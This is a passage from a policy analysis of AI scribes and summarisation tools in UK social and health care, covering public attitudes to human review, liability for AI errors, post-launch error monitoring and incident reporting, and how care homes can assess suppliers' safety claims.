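Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested how much it matters to people outside the profession that a social worker checks AI notes. They surveyed unpaid and other carers in England through an online panel and analysed 1,102 responses. Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a needs assessment at home. In the first version, the social worker types notes. In the second, AI summarises a recording, and the social worker reviews and corrects the summary. In the third, she uses the AI summary without checking it.

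The table gives net agreement for five of the nine statements, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Social worker's notes | AI summary with a check | AI summary without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| It was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| It treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
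| It respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| It gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Average ratings for typed notes and checked AI notes did not differ significantly on six of the nine statements. Typed notes did better on the other three, which covered privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information. Unchecked AI notes did worse than both on eight of the nine statements.

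The recording is identical in the two AI versions, so checking the output afterwards can't make it more private, and Alex has the same chance to speak in both. Respondents still rated the unchecked version lower on privacy and on whether Alex could express themselves. They seem to have judged the whole encounter by whether the social worker took the trouble to read the result.

The sample was not representative of the public, though almost half of the respondents cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment. A more important limit is that the social worker in the checked version makes sure the summary is accurate. No respondent read about a social worker who skims it for two minutes. A council can therefore cite the survey as evidence that people want a check, but not as evidence that they would accept the checks the Ada Lovelace researchers heard about.

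In written comments, many respondents wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and correct it too. The case for this is practical as well as moral, because patients have caught some of the errors AI scribes make. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents people who use health and care services, found scribes making both kinds of error. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case in which a scan report said "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, and the scribe recorded that the patient had it. If a clinician reviewed that note, they missed the error. But patients can correct only what they are shown and able to read, so many residents of the invented care homes could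 not do this.

### A clinic that measured what staff did with warnings

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model, as a second check on clinicians' notes and decisions. The tool shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician may open, and red for a serious one that the clinician must view before continuing. The clinician can still disagree with a red warning.

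*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw the warnings with those who did not, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

The study measured uptake by counting how often a visit ended with a red warning still in place. At first this happened in more than a third of visits, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings, so showing them had changed little. Penda then recruited colleagues to explain the tool, showed clinicians their own figures and recognised those who used it well. The share of visits ending with a red warning fell to about a fifth among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 per cent among the rest. Staff paid more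 attention to the warnings because managers actively encouraged it, so a care home that only installs software and sends round a user guide is unlikely to see the same improvement.

One reason for caution is that OpenAI staff worked on the study with Penda. Another is that the doctors rated written records, so a clinician who responded to a warning by writing a fuller note could look more competent without treating the patient differently. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent of patients said afterwards that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda planned a randomised trial with PATH, a global health organisation, to test the effect on patients more rigorously.

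The result also provides little evidence of how well people catch AI errors, because at Penda the AI checks the clinician. Penda's method is still useful: choose a number that reflects whether staff are responding, track it, and support them until it improves. A council could count the errors left in the final notes by checking them against a small sample of recordings that people had agreed to let it keep.

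### What wears review down

Healthwatch was concerned that overworked clinicians would approve notes without reading every line, Digital Trends reports. Ontario officials nevertheless cited doctors' mandatory manual review as a safeguard after the province's auditor found that approved AI scribes had produced inaccurate and incomplete notes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. They added that there had been no reports of patient harm among about 5,000 doctors who use scribes, which is weak reassurance about omissions.

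Staff may not have time to check AI output if councils use all the time it saves for new cases. Suppose a scribe cuts the time needed to write up an assessment from four hours to one, and a careful check takes another hour. A social worker who does four assessments a week saves 12 hours of writing but needs four of them for checking. If the council fills all 12 hours with new cases, she has to check in the evening or not at all. Parker argues that councils should protect time for review. Morgan refused to use the savings to raise caseloads in Dumfries and Galloway, but knew that some other areas had done so. The pressure to raise caseloads will probably grow as the first pilots become part of permanent budgets.

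Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop attending to warnings because they are usually unimportant. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible because the doctor had already considered the risk, but doctors who get used to overriding alerts also override important ones. If the invented falls flag marks 12 of a home's 40 residents every night, staff see 84 flags a week, and in most weeks none of the flagged residents will fall. Penda limited the problem by making only the red warnings compulsory.

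A social worker who visits three families on Monday and checks the drafts on Thursday has to remember who said what. Interviewees felt more present with families because they no longer had to take notes, but this also left them without an independent record to check the draft against. Meers and colleagues describe the transcript behind these summaries as temporary, so in some systems staff may soon have no other record to consult.

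The draft could even change what she remembers. Loftus, Miller and Burns, in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), showed people slides of a car accident and then asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Later, 41 per cent of this group picked the sign they had seen, compared with 75 per cent of those whose question mentioned the right one. Remembering a road sign in a laboratory is very different from remembering a family visit, but the result is another reason to check a draft the same day and, as with the invented summary, to note the main points before opening it.

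*Loss of skill.* People who rely on AI may become worse at the task and so worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

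A fall that large in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was observational, and something else may have changed. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, or to examination with or without AI. The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including 734 with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That makes other explanations, such as a different mix of patients, harder to dismiss, but it doesn't rule out loss of skill.

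Penda's clinicians, by contrast, may have learned to avoid some mistakes. Among those with the tool, the share of visits that set off a red warning fell from about 45 to 35 per cent. One possible reason is that they had to commit themselves before the AI commented, whereas the Polish doctors saw the AI's marks while they were still looking. Social workers who use scribes are closer to the Polish doctors. Meers and colleagues describe writing as central to how social workers form a professional judgement, and someone who only edits may do less of that thinking. New recruits who have never written an assessment from scratch would be the first people to study.

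### Who is held responsible

Social workers accept responsibility for whatever they sign. *Scribe and Prejudice* (Rowley) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that they "assume full responsibility" for the AI tools, although some knew much less than others about the risks. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in BASW's magazine, reports the institute's warning of "professional or legal repercussions". Care records can also become evidence in court. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of scribes is affecting the integrity of written documents and poses significant risks for family justice.

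It is fair to expect social workers to accept responsibility for errors that a careful reader would notice, such as the suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned, but much less fair for errors they could not have noticed. Parker gives the example of low-level gender bias, which Rickman found only by comparing summaries of male and female versions of the same notes. A social worker sees one version and may not know which model wrote it. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that it is unclear which models councils use.

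Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues argued in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that clinicians risk taking the blame for an AI's mistakes. Usually, the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it. She can't see how the AI reached the recommendation and has little practical control over the system, but she is held responsible because she makes the final decision. A patient who sues for negligence will naturally start with the clinician or her employer, who would have to show what was wrong with the software to pass any of the cost to the manufacturer. In the NHS the employer normally pays the compensation, but the clinician may still have to answer to her professional regulator and live with having harmed someone.

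In its call for evidence on regulating AI in healthcare, the MHRA asked who should be liable when a professional follows wrong AI advice, and when she overrides correct advice. If courts and employers blame her in both cases, she protects herself best by doing what her colleagues would do, even when another choice would be safer for the patient.

MHRA (2026) received 761 responses to its consultation, and in each of the main groups between 77 and 88 per cent said that the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had gaps. The groups differed on how serious the problem was. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public chose "insufficient", as did half of healthcare professionals and 49 per cent of healthcare providers. Industry respondents were the most satisfied, as might be expected given that the present law rarely causes them problems. Among them, 62 per cent thought existing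 laws worked in most cases but left some uncertainty, and 14 per cent thought them sufficient. People who answer a government consultation are not a random sample, so the figures show how strongly interested parties feel and cannot be read as national opinion.

Many respondents also wanted clinicians to keep responsibility for clinical judgement. The liability-sink argument may make the case for this look weaker than it is. Only the clinician has both the AI's output and the patient in front of her. If responsibility were spread over a manufacturer, a hospital and a regulator, each could assume another was checking, and a harmed patient could spend years finding out whom to sue. A professional who knows she will be held responsible for a note also has a reason to read it. Morgan relies on this incentive when he insists that staff own every record.

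Holding a clinician liable for AI errors makes her more careful only about errors she can find and has time to look for. Blaming her for the rest takes responsibility away from the people who could have prevented them. The more persuasive proposals to the MHRA therefore tied liability to control. One healthcare professional wanted it to depend on who had control, whether the reliance on the AI was reasonable, and whether the organisation's safeguards were adequate. A charity wanted manufacturers to bear most of the liability for product defects. A public body proposed that manufacturers be responsible for designing usable and robust systems, providers for deploying them safely, and clinicians for their own judgement. Lawton and colleagues would change the clinician's role itself, so that she is not just a final check on a machine's recommendation.

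Liability according to control can be hard to apply. Suppose a resident in one of the invented homes chokes after a summary omits her swallowing instruction. If the manufacturer knew how often its model made this error and did not tell the home, most of the blame should fall on the manufacturer. If it did tell the home, and the manager still gave one care worker 40 summaries to check in 15 minutes, more of the blame should fall on the home. If the care worker had the time, the training and the notes open beside the summary, but approved the summary without checking it, she should bear some of the blame. These judgements depend on facts that somebody must have recorded before the accident, including the error rate the manufacturer disclosed, the rota for that shift and what was on the care worker's screen.

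## Monitoring, updates and incidents after launch

If someone choked in one of the invented homes, an investigator would want to know how often the summaries were wrong that month and which version of the model wrote the summary on the care worker's screen. Test results from before launch would not show either, because the notes, the staff and the software all change once a product is in use. Yet manufacturers of AI medical devices do limited monitoring and mostly react to incidents, according to a March 2025 workshop reported in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025).

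### What to watch

NHS England tells organisations that adopt an AI scribe to audit its notes, and to collect and analyse their own data independently of the manufacturer. In the invented example, the manufacturer can count edits to the notes in every care home, but only staff at the home know that a resident coughed on her tea.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
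| Serious errors in a random sample | Whether the output is getting worse | A small sample misses rare errors |
| Edits and rejections | What staff object to | They fall when staff stop checking |
| Results by group | Whether some residents get worse summaries | Each group has few cases a week |
| Complaints | Harms that staff don't notice | Residents may not know that AI wrote the text |
| Near misses | Hazards that have not yet hurt anyone | They rise when staff get better at reporting |
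| Time spent on review | Whether anyone is reading | It falls as staff get used to the screen |

A serious problem for a small group can barely change the overall figures. Suppose one resident in 20 speaks little English, and the rate of serious errors in their summaries rises from 2 to 10 per cent while the rate for other residents stays at 2 per cent. A random sample of 200 summaries would contain about ten of theirs, so the expected number of errors in the sample would rise only from 4 to 4.8. The manufacturer would do better to read extra summaries about these residents and report the results separately. It can do this only if the home has recorded who they are, and participants at the MHRA workshop heard that hospitals' demographic data are often incomplete.

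NHS England also wants organisations to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to use a service because they object to AI scribes. An audit of notes would miss those who stay away, because they have no notes from the service.

### Why a falling edit rate is ambiguous

Staff edits are easy to count because the software records every one. Suppose that, at launch, every 1,000 summaries contain 20 serious errors and staff correct 12 of them. Six months later, they correct only six per 1,000. This fall could mean that the product has improved, as the manufacturer might announce, or that staff are checking less.

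| Per 1,000 summaries | At launch | Later, if the model improved | Later, if checking got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the drafts | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Errors that staff correct | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Independent sampling can distinguish between these. The software saves each draft before anyone edits it, and a reader who took no part in the review compares a random selection with the notes. If 2 per cent of drafts still contain serious errors, the model has not improved. The reader can also check whether staff corrected each error, but a weekly sample of 200 drafts would contain only about four such errors, so estimating the catch rate would take months.

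The manufacturer can get an answer sooner by repeating the pilot's test in all 25 homes as a training exercise, with 60 planted errors among several hundred summaries of made-up residents. If staff catch 36, the interval for the catch rate is again about 47 to 71 per cent, but if they catch only 18, it is 20 to 43 per cent. The intervals don't overlap, so one exercise is enough to distinguish the two explanations in the table, even if staff look a little harder than on a normal shift.

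The same ambiguity affects a dashboard called FAMOS, which the company Newton's Tree was testing in two NHS hospitals at the time of the MHRA workshop. The dashboard tracks the AI's outputs, the quality of its input data, and how often clinicians agree with it. Rising agreement may be a sign of automation bias or of the AI becoming more accurate. MHRA's report states that the dashboard can't determine whether an error has occurred, so somebody has to investigate each alert.

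### Setting an alarm

Suppose the invented manufacturer reads a random 200 of the 7,000 summaries that its 25 homes produce each week. At the baseline rate of 2 per cent, it should find about four serious errors. By chance, it will find one in some weeks and seven in others, so it needs to decide how many errors are too many. If it sets the alarm at nine or more, it will get a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks, or roughly once a year.

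If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, that alarm would go off in only about 40 per cent of weeks, because the expected number is eight, which is too few to trigger it. On average it would take two and a half weeks to go off, and by then the model would have made about 350 serious errors beyond the usual number.

| Summaries read | Errors expected | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling |
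|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 9 | 2 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 400 | 8 | 15 | 2 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 800 | 16 | 25 | 2 per cent | 92 per cent |

The manufacturer can reach 800 summaries by reading more each week or by pooling four weeks of 200. At five minutes per summary, reading 800 a week takes 67 hours, compared with 17 hours for 200. Pooling adds no reading time, but the chance reaches 92 per cent only once all four weeks fall after the change.

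Some workshop participants suggested a compromise with two thresholds, a lower one that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers action. The invented manufacturer could read 200 summaries as before and, if it found seven or more serious errors, read another 600 from the same week. It would raise an alarm if those 600 contained 20 or more serious errors. This would catch a doubling of the error rate in about 57 per cent of weeks and give a false alarm only about once in nine years. The extra reading would average about 65 summaries a week while the error rate was normal.

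Thresholds also need exact wording. The workshop suggested, as an example, that a "5% deviation" might prompt an investigation. If this meant five percentage points, serious errors in the hypothetical summaries could rise from 2 to nearly 7 per cent without prompting one. If it meant 5 per cent of the existing rate, staff would have to detect a rise from 4 errors a week to 4.2, which is impossible with a sample of this size.

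None of these samples would reliably detect a change in the rarest and most dangerous errors. If one summary in 1,000 omits a swallowing instruction, a sample of 200 will usually contain no such omission, even if the rate doubles. The software should instead check every summary about a resident whose care plan mentions swallowing, and flag any that lack the instruction for human review.

### When to switch the feature off

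*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke University paper based on discussions with US health organisations, advises hospitals to set safety thresholds before launch and to plan by then how they would pause the tool and work without it. Setting the thresholds early helps because a manager who has depended on the tool's summaries for a year will find reasons to keep using them.

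The obvious rule is to switch off after any incident in which a resident could have died. But the invented hazard log accepts some of these. Even with its controls in place, it predicts about 15 unsuitable servings a year across 25 homes, so this rule would shut the product down every month or so. The manufacturer could use three rules instead:

- If the two-stage alarm goes off, every home sees the notes in place of the summary until the manufacturer has found the cause and retested the product.
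- If wrong summaries lead to two unsuitable servings in one home within a month, that home switches the summary off. At the predicted rate, this would happen by chance about once every 16 months among all 25 homes.
- If a summary contains another resident's information, the manufacturer switches the feature off everywhere the same day, because a fault that mixes up records could affect anyone.

The senior person on shift should be able to switch off the AI summary at three in the morning without calling a manager. Staff also need to know how to work without it. A home that has relied on AI summaries for a year may have new care workers who have never given a full spoken handover, so it would be sensible to practise one every few months.

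### When the model or the prompt changes

A manufacturer can change the invented summary while leaving most of the software's code as it is, for example by switching to a newer model or editing the prompt, the written instruction that the software sends to the model with each set of notes. Even a small edit, such as adding "keep it brief", might make the model drop the sentence about thickened drinks.

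Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require suppliers to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety. MHRA expects manufacturers of scribes to check again, every time they change the product, whether device law applies. NHS England asks organisations that use scribes to make a similar check when functions change. The table shows how the invented manufacturer might do this.

| Change | Who must know | What to retest | Safety case |
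|---|---|---|---|
| Larger text on the screen | The homes | The screen, with a few care workers | Record the change |
| New wording in the prompt | The clinical safety officer and the homes, before release | The full test set, including the dangerous cases | Update the error rates; reopen if a risk rating rises |
| New underlying model | The same people, with time for each home to object | The full test set, comparisons between groups, and a silent run | Reopen, because the old error rates no longer apply |
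| New function that suggests causes of symptoms | The same people, and MHRA if the product becomes a device | Everything, after a new hazard analysis | Write a new argument |
| A home drops its spoken handover | The manufacturer | How staff now use the summary | The home reopens its own safety case |

The last row is easy to forget because the software has not changed. But a spoken handover gives staff a second chance to hear about the thickened drinks, and the original safety case may have relied on that handover.

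A retest should compare the old and new versions on the same notes. Suppose the old version makes 60 serious errors in 3,000 summaries and the new one makes 50, but only 20 errors are common to both. The new version is better overall, but 30 of its errors are new. Staff may have learned where the old version goes wrong, but they have no experience with the new one. The manufacturer should read all 30 new errors before release and tell the homes if it sees a pattern.

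Any pooled error count should restart on the day of the update. If the error rate doubles halfway through a four-week period, the manufacturer would expect about 24 errors, just short of the 25 that would trigger the alarm.

The company that hosts the model can also update it without notice. To detect this, the hypothetical manufacturer could run the same 300 sets of notes every night and look for a jump in omissions. Some workshop participants cited evidence that frequent updates can make a model's performance drift further, so a manufacturer shouldn't retrain after every alarm.

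### Approving changes in advance

For medical devices, a manufacturer may need new approval before it releases a significant change. This protects patients from untested updates, but it can delay a correction. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid that delay. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what result each must achieve, and the regulator reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release any change that stays within the plan and passes its tests. The FDA can already authorise such plans in the US.

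Suppose the hypothetical manufacturer sells its falls flag as a device that detects worsening Parkinson's disease. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model twice a year on new care home records, provided the new version finds at least as many worsening cases as the old one, in men and women separately. A version that used room sensors or covered people living at home would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

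Performance can decline over repeated updates if the plan for them is loosely written. If each new version may find one percentage point fewer cases than the last, five updates could reduce the share of cases found from 75 to 70 per cent, even though every update passes its test. The plan should therefore require each version to be compared with the one that the regulator originally approved.

In Great Britain, the MHRA workshop described these plans as a way for manufacturers to work out in advance which changes they must report. HTN reports that the National Commission says current rules do not make regular updating easy, and wants the MHRA to provide a clear way to authorise changes in advance. If a summary falls outside device law, there is no regulator to approve a plan for it, though a care provider could write similar limits into its contract.

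### Where to report an incident in England

The NHS tells organisations that adopt medical devices that manufacturers have a legal duty to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform, report safety issues to MHRA and investigate the root cause. Regulations that took effect in June 2025 strengthened these duties in Great Britain. According to the workshop report, a wrong result from a diagnostic device counts as a reportable incident under these regulations. Manufacturers report through MORE, an MHRA online system.

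Everyone else can use the Yellow Card scheme, which MHRA runs for medicines and for medical devices, including software, apps and AI. MHRA describes reporting by hospitals and care homes as an "essential activity" but not a legal requirement.

| Route | Who uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Homes, staff, residents and relatives | Finding and correcting the fault |
| Yellow Card | Anyone | Problems with medical devices, including AI |
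| Learn from Patient Safety Events, the NHS incident service | Mainly NHS staff, often through their employer's own system | Finding patterns in incidents across the country |
| CQC | Care homes, which must notify it of deaths and serious injuries; anyone with a concern | Checking whether the provider gives safe care |
| The council's safeguarding team | Anyone | Suspected abuse or neglect |
| The home's complaints procedure, then the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | Residents and relatives | An explanation, an apology or another remedy |

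It is unclear how far the Yellow Card scheme covers AI features that are not devices. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reports that MHRA wanted to hear about any suspected inaccuracies, including those in transcripts and summaries. But MHRA also told GPs to use only tools registered as devices, and in July 2026 it decided that many AI scribes are not devices. A care home that is unsure whether a tool is legally a device can still report a problem, since MHRA does not expect the person reporting to settle that question first.

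Suppose a summary in one of the invented homes omits the instruction to thicken a resident's tea. A care worker pours the resident ordinary tea, and a colleague takes the cup away in time. The home should check the other residents with swallowing problems during the same shift. It should also save the notes, the draft, the approved summary and the version number, because running the model again might not reproduce the omission. The manufacturer can then look for the same omission in the other 24 homes and warn them.

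Nobody was hurt and the summary is probably not a device, so neither the home nor the manufacturer is likely to have a legal duty to tell a regulator. The resident's daughter could report the incident by Yellow Card, but only if someone told her what had happened and that AI wrote the summary.

### Why few reports arrive

The MHRA received only five Yellow Card reports about AI scribes in the year to the beginning of May, according to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. A full-time GP who sees 25 patients a day for 200 days a year writes 5,000 notes. If one note in 10,000 contained an error worth reporting, ten such GPs would have five errors to report each year, and far more than ten GPs use scribes.

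One explanation is that clinicians do not know about the scheme. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) found limited awareness among "some healthcare professionals" that the scheme covers medical devices, including those with AI. The respondents chose to take part, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. Experts told HSJ that many providers were unaware of the scheme or too busy to use it, which is opinion, but the tiny number of reports makes it believable.

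The reporting site was also hard to use. HSJ looked up the 23 scribe suppliers then registered with NHS England and found only three on the site. The MHRA said people could have filled in a separate form. It added the other 20 suppliers after HSJ asked about them.

Even with better publicity, harms that nobody recognises as incidents would go unreported. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) expects under-reporting where harm is subtle, builds up over time or comes from a model's general performance. For example, if daily summaries slightly overstate a woman's independence for a year, nobody has a reason to file a report on any particular day.

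Manufacturers may also be reluctant to report. Workshop participants suggested that some see a report to MHRA as an admission of wrongdoing. Other participants feared that regulators would be overwhelmed if everyone reported every wrong result. MHRA says that having many reports to make does not excuse a manufacturer from its legal duty to report, but that it can agree tailored arrangements with such manufacturers.

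### Treating AI failures as patient safety events

Joyce and colleagues argue that hospitals should handle AI failures through the systems they already use for falls and medication errors. The usual definition of a patient safety event includes anything that could have caused harm, so an AI error counts even if someone catches it in time. Near misses are more common than injuries and can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone.

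Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone flags an event, a clinician who specialises in reviewing AI and the people responsible for that tool join the investigation. They record the event's cause, its severity and their response, even when no harm occurred. Dashboards show the number and severity of events for each tool and location. Duke keeps a separate record of complaints that are not safety events, such as that a tool is awkward to use or seems unfair.

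This is a sensible design because frontline staff have only one form to learn, but the paper gives no figures on how many events the flag has uncovered or whether patients are safer as a result. The flag also works only if someone realises AI was involved, which the paper says is difficult. The invented care record could help by attaching the AI summary to any incident report staff file about the same resident on the same day.

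A single hospital may see too few failures to recognise a pattern. The American College of Radiology collects certain AI tools' results from many organisations and reports back to each, which can reveal a trend sooner. England has had trouble sharing such lessons about older software. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that lessons about electronic prescribing systems often spread through informal networks, and that many hospital trusts lacked the resources or skills to assess the risks properly.

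### The investigation of AI scribes in hospitals

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England without assigning blame, has launched an investigation into the use of AI scribes in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported on 6 August that the investigation followed warnings from national bodies and others about possible safety problems.

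HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* sets out three questions: how scribes have contributed or could contribute to patient harm, what the safety risks are, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027 and has not yet announced findings.

HSSIB says it is investigating because hospitals are adopting scribes faster than people are learning about their safety implications, and because national work has concentrated on efficiency. It also sees signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that people are spotting new risks. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, calls for patients and professionals to have easy ways to raise concerns.

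The first question will be hard to answer because the reporting system is weak, so HSSIB can't simply count past incidents. It has asked patients, families, carers and staff to share their experiences. It could learn more by comparing a sample of approved notes with the recordings, where hospitals still have them and patients agree. The investigation covers acute hospital care for adults, so it will not examine the scribes that social workers use or the summaries that care homes read at handover.

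## Comparing developers' evidence with the clinical safety standards

A care home manager who needs to choose a digital record this winter can't wait for HSSIB's findings, so she has to judge suppliers by what they publish and the documents they agree to send. They mostly publish information about how the company works, such as who advised it and who checks the output, and not the explanation of how the product could hurt someone that a safety case would give.

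### Four common claims

Care software companies make similar claims in different words. Nourish promotes a human in the loop and validation with clinical experts, while Muswere-Enagbonma promotes her home care company's co-production. Beam adjusts Magic Notes based on feedback from Kingston Council staff.

A company that makes such statements may still have done its safety work, because it may send its hazard log to customers without publishing it online. The table lists what a manager could ask for in response to each claim.

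| Claim | What it can show | What the standards ask for | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A human is always in the loop" | The supplier expects somebody to see each output | Evidence that risk controls work, which includes human review | The share of planted errors that staff caught, for each dangerous type of error |
| "Validated with clinical experts" | Experts gave advice or rated some output | Rated hazards, tested controls and a clinical safety officer's approval | The test report, with the number of outputs, how testers chose them, the serious errors and the product version |
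| "Co-produced" | Service users shared some of the decisions | A search for ways the product could harm a patient, though not clearly one that includes service users | Hazard-log entries that began with a service user's comment, and the retest results |
| "Improved by customer feedback" | The supplier responds to problems that customers notice | A record of safety incidents, and a new analysis when the product changes | Incidents and near misses for each version, and the retest for the latest release |

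A supplier that says a human is "always" in the loop has described a rule for staff. To show that the rule works, it needs to test reviewers with planted errors and report how many there were, what kind they were, and who was looking for them. If it has never run such a test, its software may still hold useful evidence about the review. Suppose the invented care record stores the times at which a senior care worker opens and approves each summary. If she approved 40 summaries in 12 minutes, she had an average of 18 seconds for each, too little to compare it properly with a day's notes. Longer times would be weaker evidence of how carefully she checked, because she may have put the tablet down to answer a call bell.

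When a supplier says that clinical experts validated a product, it helps to ask what the experts were given to review. Three nurses who read 50 summaries without the original notes could spot an odd dose, but not an instruction missing from a summary. Even if they had the notes and found no serious errors, the sample is so small that the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 6 per cent, or about 60 summaries a day across the 25 homes using the invented product. The manager should also ask whether the nurses worked for the supplier.

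Co-production can reveal a hazard nobody would have tested for, as it did with Jean's cold shower, but it can't provide an error rate. A count of workshops shows only that the supplier made an effort. Another supplier that says it "consulted" residents may have done just as much and described it more accurately.

Customer feedback does improve products, but the customer is usually the care home, and a change that pleases staff can harm residents. Suppose staff ask for shorter summaries, and the manufacturer cuts the length by a third. Staff are happier, but the model leaves out more swallowing instructions. Satisfaction can also rise because unhappy customers leave. If 20 of 25 homes are satisfied and three of the other five cancel their contracts, satisfaction rises from 80 to 91 per cent without any change to the product.

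Some suppliers' published work comes much closer to what the standards require. For example, Asgari and colleagues counted the errors of Tortus AI's scribe by type and severity. If a company recommends regular sampling after release, as Nourish does, a customer could fairly ask for the company's own latest results.

### Following one resident through the documents

A manager with no engineering background can test a safety case by thinking of one resident, such as a woman who chokes on thin drinks. The hazard log should have a row for an AI summary that omits the instruction about her drinks. The manager can compare the risk ratings before and after the controls and look for evidence that justifies the difference. If the rating falls from 5 to 2 and the only control is staff training, the manufacturer has assumed that the training works. The manager should then find the controls that the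 home's own staff would have to operate and check the rota to see whether they could do so.

The date and version number are easy to check too. If the safety case report covers version 3 but the home would receive version 4, which uses a new model, the error rates in the report are for a different product.

A supplier may refuse to send the documents, or offer a one-page certificate instead. The home needs the manufacturer's record of hazards and controls for its own DCB0160 work, so a refusal is reason enough to look elsewhere, even though the product might still be safe. Buyers have trouble getting this information. An academic researcher quoted in MHRA's summary of the Commission's call for evidence wrote that transparency from vendors "is lacking, and should be required by regulations".

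### What the standards leave open

A supplier could send every document in the table without having spoken to any residents. Managers, engineers and the clinical safety officer do the work that DCB0129 sets out, and NHS Digital's guidance on machine learning adds healthcare professionals. In its recent consultation on both standards, NHS England asked "to what extent, if at all" patients and the public should be informed or engaged in how the standards keep technology safe. It probably would not have used those words if the standards already required service users to take part. Informing or engaging people also gives them much less influence than letting them help decide which errors are unacceptable.

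It is less clear whether a manufacturer has to prove that human review works. The manufacturer must verify its risk controls, including human review, but what counts as verification is open to interpretation. One clinical safety officer might accept a written policy and a training register, while another might require a measurement of the proportion of errors that reviewers catch, and both could believe they had followed the standard. NHS England accepts that AI and ambient voice technologies present "novel risk profiles" that the current standards do not adequately address.

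Harms to dignity and rights don't fit the usual severity scale well. A manufacturer can log a humiliating phrase as minor upset, but the scale has no obvious place for a council's wrong decision to refuse someone support. NHS England asked whether the word "clinical" should stay in the standards. The word may well lead people in social care to think the standards are for hospitals.

The current rules are more flexible on this point than their wording suggests. The clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional, and NHS England gives a social worker as an example. A social worker might notice sooner than a nurse that the phrase "manages to wash" could lead to a woman losing her home care. A manufacturer can also invite residents to its hazard workshops and add rows for lost dignity, and a buyer can ask whether it has done so.

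### NHS England's review

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, health and care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory. Participants thought voluntary compliance would not be enough when care depends heavily on digital systems, and they knew of no other standard that could serve the same purpose.

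NHS England reports that every group also identified important gaps, including AI governance, the ways complex systems affect one another, collaboration between organisations, digital inclusion and modern development practices. The groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch. Many participants favoured tiered requirements, as for medical devices, with riskier products having to meet more of them.

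People who work with a standard every day may be inclined to keep it, and clinical safety officers have an interest in a rule that requires organisations to appoint them. Manufacturers have less reason to defend the standards because they pay to comply, so their support is more persuasive. NHS England's summary doesn't give the number of participants or break down their views by occupation.

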